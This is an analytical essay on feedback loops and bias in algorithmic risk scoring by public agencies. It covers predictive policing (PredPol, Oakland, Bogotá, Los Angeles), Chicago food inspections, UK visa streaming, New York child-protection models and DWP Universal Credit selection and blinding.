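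The correct solution to the quadratic is the root between 0 and 1. The solution printed in the paper has a minus sign before the square root, which is right only when D is positive, and here it would give −7.08. The paper's shorter approximation, the true share multiplied by R/(R + D), gives 65% for these areas, which more than doubles the error. When D is small compared with R, a better approximation is that the error is about −(D/R)·s·(1 − s), where s is the true share. This gives 3.3 points here.

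How much damage the loop does depends mostly on how many of the records come from patrols. For the same two areas, the equation gives these results:

| Weight on discovered incidents | Share of new records that patrols discover | Long-run share of patrols in area A (true share 56.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56.7% |
| 0.11 | 6% | 57.1% |
| 0.50 | 34% | 59.9% |
| 0.75 | 61% | 65.7% |
| 0.90 | 83% | 77.6% |
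| 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives a rough guide to where ordinary crime falls in this table. Victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police on the scene about 6%, with the rest coming from sources such as alarms and other officials. At 6%, the loop changes the answer by less than half a point. Drug possession, hygiene faults and irregular benefit claims must be much nearer the bottom of the table, because officials usually find them by looking for them. A small distortion calculated for burglary is therefore weak evidence that an inspectorate's predictions will be distorted as little.

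The equation also simplifies how predictive policing works. It has two areas instead of hundreds, though Ensign and colleagues expected the same problem with more. It sends patrols in proportion to the records, while PredPol flags a fixed number of the highest-scoring squares, so a small error near the cut-off can move a whole patrol. It also assumes that patrols do not deter crime and that officers look equally hard everywhere. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol for a year at a time, its predictions varied widely between runs, and it still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports in the data. Discarding some of the discovered incidents before training brought its average predictions close to the true rates.

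### When residents report at different rates

The assumption most likely to fail is that reports follow the true crime rate. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, dropped this assumption in a simulation of Bogotá with no discovered incidents. The city's chamber of commerce asks about 10,000 people in 19 districts whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they told the police. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of victims had reported the crime.

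The researchers simulated six years of crimes to match these figures, then deleted the ones that victims would not have reported. They trained a model much like PredPol's on the remaining crimes and used it to select the 50 grid cells, each a kilometre square, with the most predicted crime. A second model trained on every crime did well in all districts, but the model trained on reported crimes selected too few hot spots in some districts and too many in others. In Usaquén, which had the highest victimisation rate in the city and the lowest reporting rate, it selected only 20.4% of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it selected 126.1%. A cell in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model would flag it.

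This is an error in the data, not a feedback loop, since nothing the police did in the simulation affected later records. It can still be the larger problem. Suppose that people in the busier Oakland area, A, report 20% of incidents and people in B report 30%. A model that used only reports would send A 46.6% of the patrols, ten percentage points too few. Including the officers' discoveries at equal weight would raise A's share to 59.8%, because the loop shifts patrols toward A and so offsets the underreporting there. If A's residents report 30% and B's 20%, reports alone would give A 66.2%, and adding discoveries would raise that to 75.8%. An agency that drops discovered incidents removes the loop, but whether its predictions improve depends on reporting rates that it probably does not know.

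The agency also cannot guess reporting rates from a neighbourhood's income or ethnicity. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both people were Black, against 25–33% for other pairings, and in which poorer neighbourhoods did not consistently report less. Police also decide which complaints to record. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* describes research in Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from the white working class. A reported incident can therefore depend on the agency even when no patrol was nearby.

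Even a good victim survey only partly corrects the predictions. When Akpinar and colleagues divided each district's predictions by its reporting rate, the number of hot spots per district was nearly right, but the model often picked the wrong cells within the district. Correcting that would take separate surveys of hundreds of very small areas.

Some researchers use reports more modestly. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) flags areas whose pattern of reports differs from that of similar areas, without trying to estimate unreported crime. In *Automated Call for Action*, Jurkevicius and Hsu (2026) built a prototype for environmental inspection that screens pollution incidents at two Dutch coke plants. They give it residents' complaints as context, not as evidence of a violation, partly because reporting rates differ between areas.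 They also cite a Chinese dataset in which inspectors could not verify about a quarter of complaints.

### PredPol's defence

PredPol's makers objected that the Oakland simulation modelled something their product did not do. PredPol (2019) said it used only the type, place and time of each incident and a case number, and that this information came "directly from the victim". According to Akpinar and colleagues, the company had also said it did not use arrests, drug offences or traffic citations. If these claims are accurate, most of its customers were near the top of the table above, where the loop has little effect.

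Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which also worked on the Allegheny audit. She wrote that the Oakland data were crime reports, including incidents that did not lead to an arrest, and that about 65% concerned possession. She added that her argument did not depend on drugs, because any police data will reflect uneven attention or uneven reporting. This is right about bias, and the Bogotá simulation supports it, but it goes too far as a claim about feedback. Officers who spend longer on a street may well find 20% more drug possession, but the owner of a burgled house will usually call the police whether or not a patrol has been past.

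PredPol's actual uses did not fully match the company's description. Upturn, an American non-profit, lists drug crime among the types that PredPol sought to predict. The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* reports that police in Kent, England, used it for nuisance crimes, which leave officers a lot of discretion. The same algorithm can have a strong feedback loop or almost none, depending on the records that the customer feeds into it, so an agency cannot tell whether a loop will distort its predictions just from knowing which algorithm it has bought.

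*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides the best field evidence for this, from an unnamed American jurisdiction of over a million people. In November 2019, its police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used in their daily predictions, and officers began to receive a different set of map squares to patrol. PredPol kept computing the old set but did not send it to them. Jabri could therefore compare squares that officers had been told to patrol with similar squares that they had not been told to patrol. Serious property and violent crime was nearly 30% lower in the patrolled squares, with no sign that it had moved to neighboring areas. Traffic incidents seemed to rise, although the evidence for that is weak.

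Predictions of burglary would therefore be partly self-defeating, while predictions that counted traffic stops as incidents would be self-reinforcing. Jabri had no data on where officers went, so the estimates show the effects of delivering a prediction, not of a known amount of patrolling. Deterrence has a small effect in the urn model. For the two Oakland areas, using only reported crimes and assuming a 30% drop in crime wherever the officer goes, A's long-run share would be 55.7%, one percentage point too low.

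### The Los Angeles arrest study

PredPol's founders also had evidence from a field trial. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with twenty 500-foot boxes to patrol when they had time. Either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random, had drawn the boxes, and the officers did not know which. The predictions covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Excluding days when no analyst was available, the analysis covered 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days.

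Across whole divisions, the number of arrests and the ethnic mix of the people arrested were much the same on both kinds of day. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on days when the algorithm drew the map. The researchers attributed the increase to better predictions, since the algorithm's boxes also contained far more reported crime, and they compared arrests per reported crime instead.

| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
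|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

This is evidence against one version of the worry, that officers arrest more freely once a computer has labeled a place dangerous. The adjustment is fair only if the patrols did not add to the recorded crime, which seems a reasonable assumption for burglary and car theft.

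The trial provides only weak evidence on whether the ethnic mix of arrests differed between the analysts' boxes and the algorithm's. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. With so few arrests, chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and the researchers' test across all three divisions found no significant difference. The trial could also have missed a real difference of several percentage points because there were so few arrests.

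It also compared the algorithm with analysts, whose own choices may have been skewed. Brantingham and colleagues said they could not tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. They were optimistic about other places that used the same data and methods, but thought "pessimism may be warranted" if a police force predicted arrests or discretionary crimes instead.

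The trial was not designed to measure feedback and provides very little evidence about it. No division took part for more than eight months. The two kinds of map alternated at random, and the crimes recorded on both kinds of day presumably went into the same database, so any distortion from the algorithm's patrols would have affected the analysts' maps too. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial did not examine where patrols became concentrated after long use.

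It also did not establish that the algorithm was better than the analysts at preventing crime. At average levels of patrol, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts'. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that summarises evaluations, presents the 7.4% as a significant improvement over the analysts, but Brantingham and colleagues wrote that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm had done better.

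### What became of PredPol

By 2015 almost sixty American cities were using PredPol. Outsiders first saw its real predictions in 2021, after journalists found them on an unsecured server that the Los Angeles police website linked to. The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million predictions made for 38 police forces between 2018 and early 2021. In each jurisdiction, the areas with the most predictions tended to have more Black, Latino and poor residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. This matched existing arrest patterns, and The Markup concluded that the software at best reproduced the way officers already worked.

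The Markup could not establish whether the predictions had also changed the records. Nearly every force refused to say how its officers had responded to the predictions. In the 11 forces that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the flagged areas were the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. Officers may have been ignoring the software, in which case there was no feedback loop.

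A 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders found that in Indianapolis the company's algorithm would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrolling as White residents. The study also presented a modified algorithm that narrowed the gap but was somewhat less accurate. PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that the company had not adopted it because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods" where people were most often victims of crime.

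The Los Angeles predictions in the data stop in April 2020, and those for 19 other forces also end before January 2021, in many cases probably because the force had stopped using the product. The Markup reported that PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in March 2021 and closed at the end of 2023.

The usual alternative to predictive policing is hot spots policing rather than random patrol. It maps recent crimes and sends patrols to the densest areas, using the same records. Semsar and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation with Baltimore's crime data. In each of eight settings, they assigned 40 or 400 officers a day for 300 days and gave every officer in a neighbourhood a 50% chance of detecting each crime there. In half of the settings, residents also reported 40% of crimes. PredPol's algorithm detected the most crime in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest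 gap between the average police shares of Black and White neighbourhoods. But patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings with PredPol, compared with six for a hot spots method that used one month of data and three for one that used a longer history. The result for the longer history fits the urn model, in which old records slow the loop.

The direction of the bias depended on the data. When the researchers trained PredPol's algorithm on aggravated assaults, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, and when they trained it on all recorded crime, patrols mostly shifted towards White ones. These results need the same caution as those from the urn model, because the simulation assumed no deterrence and the same reporting rate everywhere. It also treated Baltimore's crime records as complete and accurate, so it could not detect any bias already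 in them. According to Semsar and colleagues, Baltimore's police have used predictive tools since about 2018, although no one had first evaluated how the tools would behave there over the long run.

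## Using scores to order cases or to decide which cases are handled

Feedback is hard to avoid in police patrols, because officers discover crime only where they go. An agency that handles individual cases can avoid it more easily, because it can choose how to use a score. It can use the score to close or refuse a case, to open one, to set the order of work, or to add an extra check to a case that is already open. Closing, refusing and opening cases are forms of gating, in which the score determines whether the agency handles a case at all. With prioritising, the agency handles every case and uses the score only to choose which ones come first or get an extra check.

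| Use of the score | What the agency never records | Harm an error does |
|---|---|---|
| Close or refuse a case | Whether the refused claimant was entitled, or the closed report concerned a child in danger | An entitled person goes without money, or a child stays in danger |
| Open a case | Violations in the cases it left alone | A blameless person faces an investigation, while violations elsewhere continue |
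| Set the order of work | Nothing, if staff reach the end of the list | A serious case waits |
| Add a second look | What a second look would have found in the other cases | A blameless person answers more questions, or a serious case gets only the ordinary check |

An agency that uses scores to decide which cases to open can learn from only one kind of mistake. If it investigates a high-scoring business and finds no violation, it records that result and can use it to train the next version of the model. It has no record of violations at low-scoring businesses it didn't investigate. Using scores to close cases is worse, because a wrongly closed case looks the same as a rightly closed one until someone appeals or makes a new report. In Allegheny County, much of what the county can learn about families under the hotline software's low-risk default comes from supervisors who override it.

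Giving only some cases a second look can distort the records, even if every case has a record. Suppose two groups of 1,000 open cases each contain 100 real problems. Ordinary handling finds 40% of problems, and a second look raises this to 80%. If only one group gets the second look, the agency will record 80 problems in that group and 40 in the other. A model trained on those totals will rate the first group twice as risky as the second. The agency can avoid this by saving the first official's findings before the second look begins and training the model only on those findings.

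### When a ranking becomes a gate

Suppose an inspectorate ranks 1,000 premises, of which 100 have a violation. If it inspects them all within the year, it will have 1,000 records and find about 100 violations, however accurate the ranking was. The score changes only the date of each visit. A dirty kitchen at the bottom of the list stays dirty longer, but its inspection record eventually contradicts its low score.

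Now suppose the inspectorate can manage only 300 visits, and the model ranks 60 of the 100 violations in the top 300. The hit rate is 20%. The other 700 premises go unvisited because of their rank, so the year's records contain nothing about them or their 40 violations. The true violation rate is 10%, but the inspectorate will estimate 6% if it counts unvisited premises as clean, or 20% if it assumes that the hit rate applies everywhere.

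Using scores to decide which cases are handled does the most harm where the model is most wrong. Suppose 200 of the premises are home caterers with no inspection history, and the model ranks all of them below 300th place although their violation rate is also 10%. If inspectors visited every premises, they would find about 20 violations among the caterers in the first year, and retraining would raise the caterers' scores. If they visit only the top 300, they collect no data on the caterers, so the new training data contain nothing that would raise the caterers' ranking.

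When an agency has limited capacity, whether a ranking only orders cases or also decides which ones are handled depends largely on when a case can return to the list. Suppose an inspectorate can make 300 visits a year and has 1,000 places to inspect. If it takes each place off the list after a visit until all 1,000 have been visited, it will have a record for every place after 40 months. If it instead re-ranks all 1,000 every January, last year's violators may go straight back to the top, and inspectors may never reach the bottom.

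Ordering cases by score can end up determining which cases are handled, even if nobody decided that it should. If 1,000 complaints arrive each year and staff handle 900, always taking the highest score first, the backlog grows by 100 a year and consists of the complaints with the lowest scores, which are officially still waiting. A maximum waiting time would expose the staff shortage, because the office would start to exceed it, but it would not add any staff.

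### Chicago's food inspections

Chicago's health department comes close to inspecting every food business in its charge. It makes routine, unannounced visits to more than 15,000 of them, most twice a year and the lower-risk ones every year or two. In 2015, the department began using predictions of critical violations, which pose an immediate health hazard, to help decide the order of these visits (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019, *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*). The director of food protection considers the scores alongside other information when scheduling inspections.

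The original trial was a simulation using past inspections. The developers trained the model on 17,075 inspections from September 2011 to April 2014, about 14% of which had found a critical violation. They then reordered 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014 by predicted risk, keeping the number of visits per day the same. On average, restaurants with a critical violation would have been inspected 7.4 days earlier, or about an eighth of the two-month period. The first half of the new schedule contained 69% of the restaurants with a critical violation, compared with about 50% expected from a random order. The gain varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 days, and some restaurants with violations would have been inspected later than they actually were.

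This calculation assumes that an inspector would have found the same thing on any other day in the two months. Kannan and colleagues doubted this because two violations related to food temperature and storage were more frequent in summer. The pattern held when they compared 8,783 inspections within 51 restaurant chains, so differences in the mix of restaurants inspected did not explain it.

A seasonal pattern like this could create a loop even if every premises were inspected during the year. Suppose 1,000 equally well-run kitchens each have a 12% chance of failing in summer and an 8% chance in winter. If the model sends inspectors to the 500 highest-scoring kitchens in summer and to the rest in winter, they will find about 60 violations in the first group and 40 in the second. A model retrained on those results could then schedule the first group for summer again. Using the day's temperature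 as an input partly prevents this in Chicago's model. Under its weights, a day 50°F hotter raises a 14% chance of a violation to about 17%.

The model's largest weights are for the inspectors. It is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each input to get the logarithm of the odds of a violation. The city sorted its inspectors into six groups to protect their identities. The strictest group, which cited critical violations in 41% of inspections, has a weight of +1.555, and the most lenient, which cited them in about 2.5%, has a weight of −1.306. A critical violation at the previous inspection adds only 0.427, and each year since the last visit adds 0.097. All else equal, a restaurant linked to the most lenient group would need to have waited 29 years longer than one linked to the strictest group to get the same score. In the trial, all 99 restaurants linked to the strictest group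 were among the first 234 visited.

Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, compared results at restaurants that more than one group of inspectors had visited, and confirmed that the groups' results differed because of the inspectors, not the restaurants. The groups work in different parts of the city, so the model's schedule favoured some areas over others. Violations were found sooner than average in four of Chicago's nine regions and at least ten days later than average in two. The department's ordinary schedule had treated the regions almost equally. Comparisons by race and income showed only small effects, though the researchers weren't sure their method could detect larger ones.

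Singh and colleagues' most successful remedy was to keep the original model and use its scores to sort each inspector group's own list, which made the notable differences between the groups negligible. Removing the inspectors from the training data helped less than one might expect, because other inputs carried some of the same information, and three more elaborate ways of retraining the model also left gaps. Sorting within groups lost some of the predicted gain in speed, but part of that gain may never have been achievable, because a schedule that puts all of the strictest inspectors' visits first would either leave their colleagues idle or give visits to colleagues who might not record the same violations.

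It is also unclear whether the model helped once the city was using it. Kannan and colleagues found that hit rates for several kinds of violation rose after January 2015, both in routine inspections and in those that followed a complaint. They reasoned that if the model had been catching problems earlier, inspections after complaints should not have found violations more often. City staff said changes to the inspection programme could explain the increase. Stricter inspectors would raise both hit rates and could hide a real benefit, so the comparison doesn't show that the model failed.

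Hit rates are a particularly poor way to compare ordering with gating, because an agency that has to work through the whole list will have a lower hit rate than one that can stop near the top. Between November 2016 and March 2017, Chicago also tried a system called FINDER, which used Google search and location data to pick out restaurants that might be making people ill. Its hit rate was 52.3%, compared with 22.7% for routine inspections. But FINDER led to only 132 inspections, which found about 69 restaurants with violations, while the 9,495 routine inspections found more than 2,100.

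Inspecting every establishment, as Chicago does, clearly limits feedback better than using scores to decide which ones to inspect, and Kannan and colleagues also judged that it lowered the risk. It does not prevent feedback through inspectors' decisions, because they still determine what is recorded as a violation. Inspectors do not see the scores, but one who notices a restaurant unusually early in the schedule may guess why and inspect it more strictly. The published model could not have been affected by this, since its training data ended before the city began using it. A retrained version could be, and Chicago had a good reason to retrain after adopting a new food code in July 2018.

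### The Home Office's visa ratings

A system for sorting visa applications shows how a loop can form even when officials decide every case. From 2015 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" to rate applications green, amber or red, partly on the basis of nationality. Red applications got closer scrutiny than green ones.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a legal campaign group. They said the Home Office kept a secret list of suspect nationalities, whose applicants were likely to get a red rating and then a refusal. They argued that past refusals helped determine which nationalities the Home Office treated as risky, so a high refusal rate for one country's applicants made later applicants from that country more likely to be refused.

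As an invented example, suppose that 10% of applicants from each of two countries fail to meet the rules. Officials check the green country's applications lightly and refuse 8%. They search the red country's applications for problems, give applicants less benefit of the doubt, and refuse 14%. If refusals feed into the next ratings, the red country's rating will seem justified. The Home Office could find out whether visitors it admitted went home on time, but not whether the people it refused would have done so.

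The Home Office stopped using the tool on 7 August 2020, before the court had heard the case, so no court ruled on whether the loop existed. The Home Office promised to redesign the process and to consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, but it did not accept the campaigners' allegations. A higher refusal rate among red applications would not have settled whether the loop existed, since both real differences in risk and harsher scrutiny would produce one. The loop is still plausible, and it could arise without machine learning if the rating depended on earlier refusals.

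### New York's severe-harm model

New York City's child-protection agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), uses a model's scores to choose which open investigations get a second review. According to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse*, the agency launched the model in 2018. It uses 279 variables and was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. Senior specialists can review only 200 to 300 cases a month. After reviewing a case, a specialist may meet the investigators and tell them to interview more relatives, consult the agency's lawyers or refer the family to services.

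*Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) reports 60,000 investigations a year, so about 4% to 6% would get this review. The rest still get an ordinary investigation. This is much safer than using the score to close low-scoring cases, because a child whom the model wrongly rates as safe still has an investigator.

In an internal audit, ACS acknowledged that the model's predictions "are more likely to be incorrect than correct". This is largely because severe harm is rare. Suppose that 1% of the 60,000 investigations, or 600, would end in severe harm, and that the model selects 3,000 cases a year, including half of those 600. Nine out of ten selections would be wrong, but the model would still do ten times better than random selection. ACS also found that the model predicted past harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under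 one or a caretaker had misused drugs or alcohol. Whether so many mistaken selections are acceptable depends on how the review affects families that did not need it.

ACS has not studied how the review affects the outcome of a case, including whether it makes a child's removal more likely. Its spokesperson told The Markup that it was not feasible to design such an experiment. Withholding review from the families who seem most dangerous would be hard to justify, but the monthly limit already leaves out families who score almost as high as those selected. The agency could compare how often children are removed from families just above and just below the cut-off, without changing anyone's treatment. With so few removals, it might need several years of data, and the estimate would apply only to families near the cut-off, but it would be better than none.

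Severe harm is a better target than foster placement because an agency cannot cause it merely by deciding on it. If the training cases all date from 2013 and 2014, the model also cannot have learned from reviews that began in 2018. Washington gives a longer training period, 2009 to 2017, but that also ends before the reviews began. Retraining on later cases would introduce the effects of the reviews, including any injuries they prevented.

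The inputs are a bigger concern, because they keep changing even if the agency never retrains the model. They include a family's past dealings with ACS, injuries that caseworkers found earlier, and the number and length of calls about the child. A review that leads investigators to interview more people may add to the history that raises the family's next score. Jasmine Mitchell, a New York mother, went through two investigations that ACS found to be baseless, and she blamed them on an ex-boyfriend and a business partner. Nobody has said that the model selected either of her cases, but a model that counts calls could give a family like hers a higher score after each malicious call.

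ACS uses another model, which predicts repeat maltreatment, to help judge whether a family is ready to leave preventive services. At least 70 of that model's inputs come from an assessment that caseworkers fill in while the family is receiving services, and at least 21 concern the family's enrolment in therapy programmes. A high score could keep a family in services longer, which would generate more of the records the model uses. This use is closer to gating than the severe-harm review is, because the score can affect when a case ends.

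*Calculated Risks* (Washington, 2026) reports that ACS had gone from two models to five, including some that prioritise families for housing. Several of the 12 Black parents in the study said that being flagged had moved them up the queue for public housing. A high score can therefore help a family get something it wants, though the same parents also described service requirements and decisions that they believed depended on risk judgments they could not see.

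### Reviews of Universal Credit claims

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is moving towards using a model to choose which existing benefit claims to check. In November 2026 it told MPs about a limited live test on claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department said staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that the model might disadvantage some claimants.

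The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes how the review programme, Targeted Case Review, grew from seven staff in February 2022 to several thousand, including about 2,600 working for a contractor. By March 2025 they had reviewed 1.15 million claims. The department chose most of the claims using simple rules about circumstances that suggest a higher risk of error, and picked some at random. A learned model would therefore replace or supplement the rules in a system that was already choosing people automatically.

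Reviewers found 20% of the claims incorrect in 2024–25. The department had expected 24%, the same share it found in a separate random sample of claims. The random sample counted any error of 10p or more, while reviewers looked for larger sums, so the lower rate is weak evidence that the rules did worse than chance. A fairer comparison would use the claims picked at random for the same kind of review, and would count the money involved as well as the number of errors. The National Audit Office put the programme's savings at £581 million and its cost at about £358 million, or roughly £500 saved and £310 spent per review. Those averages include the randomly chosen claims and don't show how much the selection rules contributed.

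When the department selects claims for review, it decides which cases to open, so errors in the other claims go unrecorded. The selection would affect only the order of cases if the department reviewed every claimant once before reviewing anyone again. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect the programme to reach millions of claimants, but some people have already had several reviews. If the department trains its model on past reviews, the training data will mostly describe the kinds of claim that its old rules flagged as suspicious.

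The month before, the department answered a parliamentary question about how many claims AI models had referred for investigation. It said that it did not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The word "directly" matters because a reviewer who suspects fraud passes the claim to the counter-fraud team. If a model chooses the claim for review, it has helped start the investigation even though a person made the referral. The department also has a model that sends some requests for Universal Credit advances to caseworkers.

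### Whether it is enough that staff make every decision

Both ACS and the DWP reply to critics that people, not models, make the decisions. Human review is a substantial safeguard against the worst errors. A specialist in New York can conclude that a high-scoring family is safe, and only a small share of the agency's cases end in a child's removal. A British reviewer can find that a claim is correct and close the file. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* points out that a review may also reveal that the department has been paying the claimant too little.

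The reply does not address the burden of the review itself, which begins before anyone makes a decision. A Universal Credit claimant has two weeks to supply the evidence a reviewer asks for and then has a telephone interview. Missing the deadline can lead to a suspended payment, even if the claim was correct. Reviewers can send reminders, arrange extra support or pause a review while someone is in hospital, but these measures depend on staff noticing that a claimant needs them.

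They did not work for a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose doctor had warned the department that she was at risk of suicide. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports that her first review lasted from August 2024 to July 2025 and ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. The department is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews, but it started another less than three months later. It apologised after she complained, then resumed the review in March 2026. That review ended in May, and the next began in November, again within six months. A complaints body found that staff had ignored her requests to speak to the department's welfare team. The department has apologised and told her that she will face no more reviews. Her case shows that a review can do serious harm even when staff make every decision.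 There is no evidence that a model chose her claim, and one case cannot show how common such treatment is.

The reply is an even weaker answer to the concern about feedback. If a model's scores determine which claims staff examine, the findings will reflect those scores even if every reviewer is careful and every finding is correct. In New York, the extra interviews that follow a review can reveal true facts about a family that nobody would have learned about a similar family with a slightly lower score. Reviewers can correct mistaken scores in the cases they examine, but their work provides no information about the cases nobody examined.

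Agencies can reduce both the burden and the feedback by limiting how soon a case can return to the list. The DWP does this with a six-month gap. A longer gap after a review that found nothing wrong would spare more people repeat reviews and leave capacity for claims nobody has checked. The Bristol case suggests that agencies cannot rely on staff to apply such a rule by hand, so the software that selects claims should enforce it.

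## Hiding scores from the staff who decide cases

Even when staff make every decision, an agency must choose how much to tell them about why they were given a case. An official who knows that a model rated a case high risk may ask for more documents or read an ambiguous answer less generously. Either reaction makes the official more likely to record a violation, which then seems to confirm the rating and becomes part of the next model's training data.

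Agencies can try to prevent scores from influencing decisions by blinding, which means hiding both the score and the fact that a model picked the case from the official who decides it. Blinding affects only how officials decide cases, not which cases they receive.

### The Universal Credit Advances model

DWP uses blinding in its checks on Universal Credit advances. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for some or all of it early. DWP paid 1.4 million of these advances in 2024–25, worth about £0.8 billion. Before DWP pays an advance, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent and sends high-risk requests to an official, who approves or declines them.

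DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes how the department hides the model's assessment from the official who decides the case. DWP sends the referral without a risk rating and does not tell the official that the model made it. It also sends a control group of randomly selected requests through the same check, so the official cannot assume that the model flagged every case.

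These precautions matter more here than in most systems because the model's target comes from the outcomes of past advance requests. The officials who read the referrals also help create the records used to train the model, and no outside body, such as a court or hospital, determines the outcomes. DWP retrains the model if its performance drops significantly or if a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities, so officials' decisions can feed into later versions.

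DWP also measures how well the model works by comparing officials' decisions on the flagged requests with their decisions on the randomly selected control group. It reports that in 2024–25 the model was "around 3 times more effective" at identifying fraud risk. The reliability of that figure depends on whether officials treated the two groups alike.

### What suspicion does to the figures

Suppose 6% of flagged requests and 2% of randomly chosen ones are fraudulent, so the model is three times better than chance. Officials catch every fraud, but they also wrongly refuse 2% of the honest claimants they are suspicious of.

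| | Flagged requests | Random requests | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True fraud | 6.0% | 2.0% | 3.0 | 4.0 points |
| Refusals if officials suspect only flagged requests | 7.9% | 2.0% | 3.9 | 5.9 points |
| Refusals if officials cannot tell the requests apart | 7.9% | 4.0% | 2.0 | 3.9 points |

If officials know which requests the model flagged, their mistakes make the model look 3.9 times better than chance. If they don't know, and are equally suspicious of everyone, they make mistakes on both flagged and unflagged requests, and the ratio falls to 2, which is also wrong. The percentage-point difference between the two groups' refusal rates is a better guide. When officials wrongly refuse a share s of honest claimants, a group with a true fraud rate of p has a refusal rate of s + (1 − s)p. When the scores are hidden, s is the same in both groups, so the measured difference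 is (1 − s) times the true difference, or 98% of it here.

Suspicion could instead make officials more thorough. Suppose they never refuse an honest claimant, but catch 60% of fraud in an ordinary check and 90% when they know that a case is high risk. Without blinding, they would record fraud in 5.4% of flagged requests and 1.2% of random ones, a ratio of 4.5. With blinding and ordinary checks throughout, the rates would be 3.6% and 1.2%, which gives the correct ratio of 3 but understates the difference. An agency that doesn't know which kind of mistake its staff make should therefore publish both rates, so that readers can work out the ratio and the difference. In this example, blinding would also cause officials to miss 18 more frauds in every 1,000 flagged requests.

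DWP's record gives the ratio without the two rates. If its officials cannot tell the groups apart, and make the same mistakes as in the first example, a recorded ratio of 3 would mean that the model is about five times as good as chance. If they can tell, and suspect only the flagged requests, it would mean that the model is about twice as good as chance. These figures assume that 2% of random requests are fraudulent. The official statistics are too vague to check that, because they put fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 between £0 and £60 million.

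Blinding stops officials' suspicion from counting as the model's success, but it doesn't remove the suspicion. In the first example, officials still refuse about 19 honest people in every 1,000 flagged requests, and they now also refuse about 20 honest people in every 1,000 randomly selected requests. Those 20 would probably have received their money automatically if the department had not picked them for the control group. The harm at DWP is somewhat limited because claimants can ask again after a refusal, which does not automatically end their main claim. When an official approves a flagged request, the median delay is one day longer than for a request approved automatically.

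The mistakes also remain in the training data, where honest people would account for about a quarter of the refusals among flagged requests and half of those among random ones. Because the mistakes fall evenly on honest claimants, they do not make the model more likely to flag the kinds of claimant it already flags. They would no longer fall evenly if officials distrusted some claimants for reasons of their own, such as an unfamiliar name or a hostel address. Officials would still see these details with the score hidden, and a model trained on their refusals could learn their prejudice.

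### When a referral is itself a warning

An official can learn a good deal just from being sent a case. DWP approves some advance requests automatically, so a request that reaches a person has already been selected at least once. In the invented example, if nine out of ten referrals are flagged, 5.6% of all referrals are fraudulent, compared with 2% of requests picked at random. An official who knew this would be right to treat every referral as nearly three times as risky as an ordinary request. With equal numbers of flagged and random requests, the figure would be 4%, still twice the rate among random requests.

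DWP withholds the number of cases the model handles, and the published record does not include the share that are random. Adding random cases would make the blinding more convincing, but it would also mean checking more people for no particular reason. An official who has handled hundreds of referrals may also notice that certain combinations of age, address and bank details keep turning up in the files, and work out which cases the model picked.

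An agency could easily test for this by asking officials, after each decision, to guess whether the case was flagged or random. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding works. If they do better, the agency can compare refusal rates between the cases they believed were flagged and the rest, separately for the flagged and the random requests. The comparison would be imperfect, since officials might guess "flagged" because a case looked bad, but a large difference among the random requests would be reason to doubt the headline ratio.

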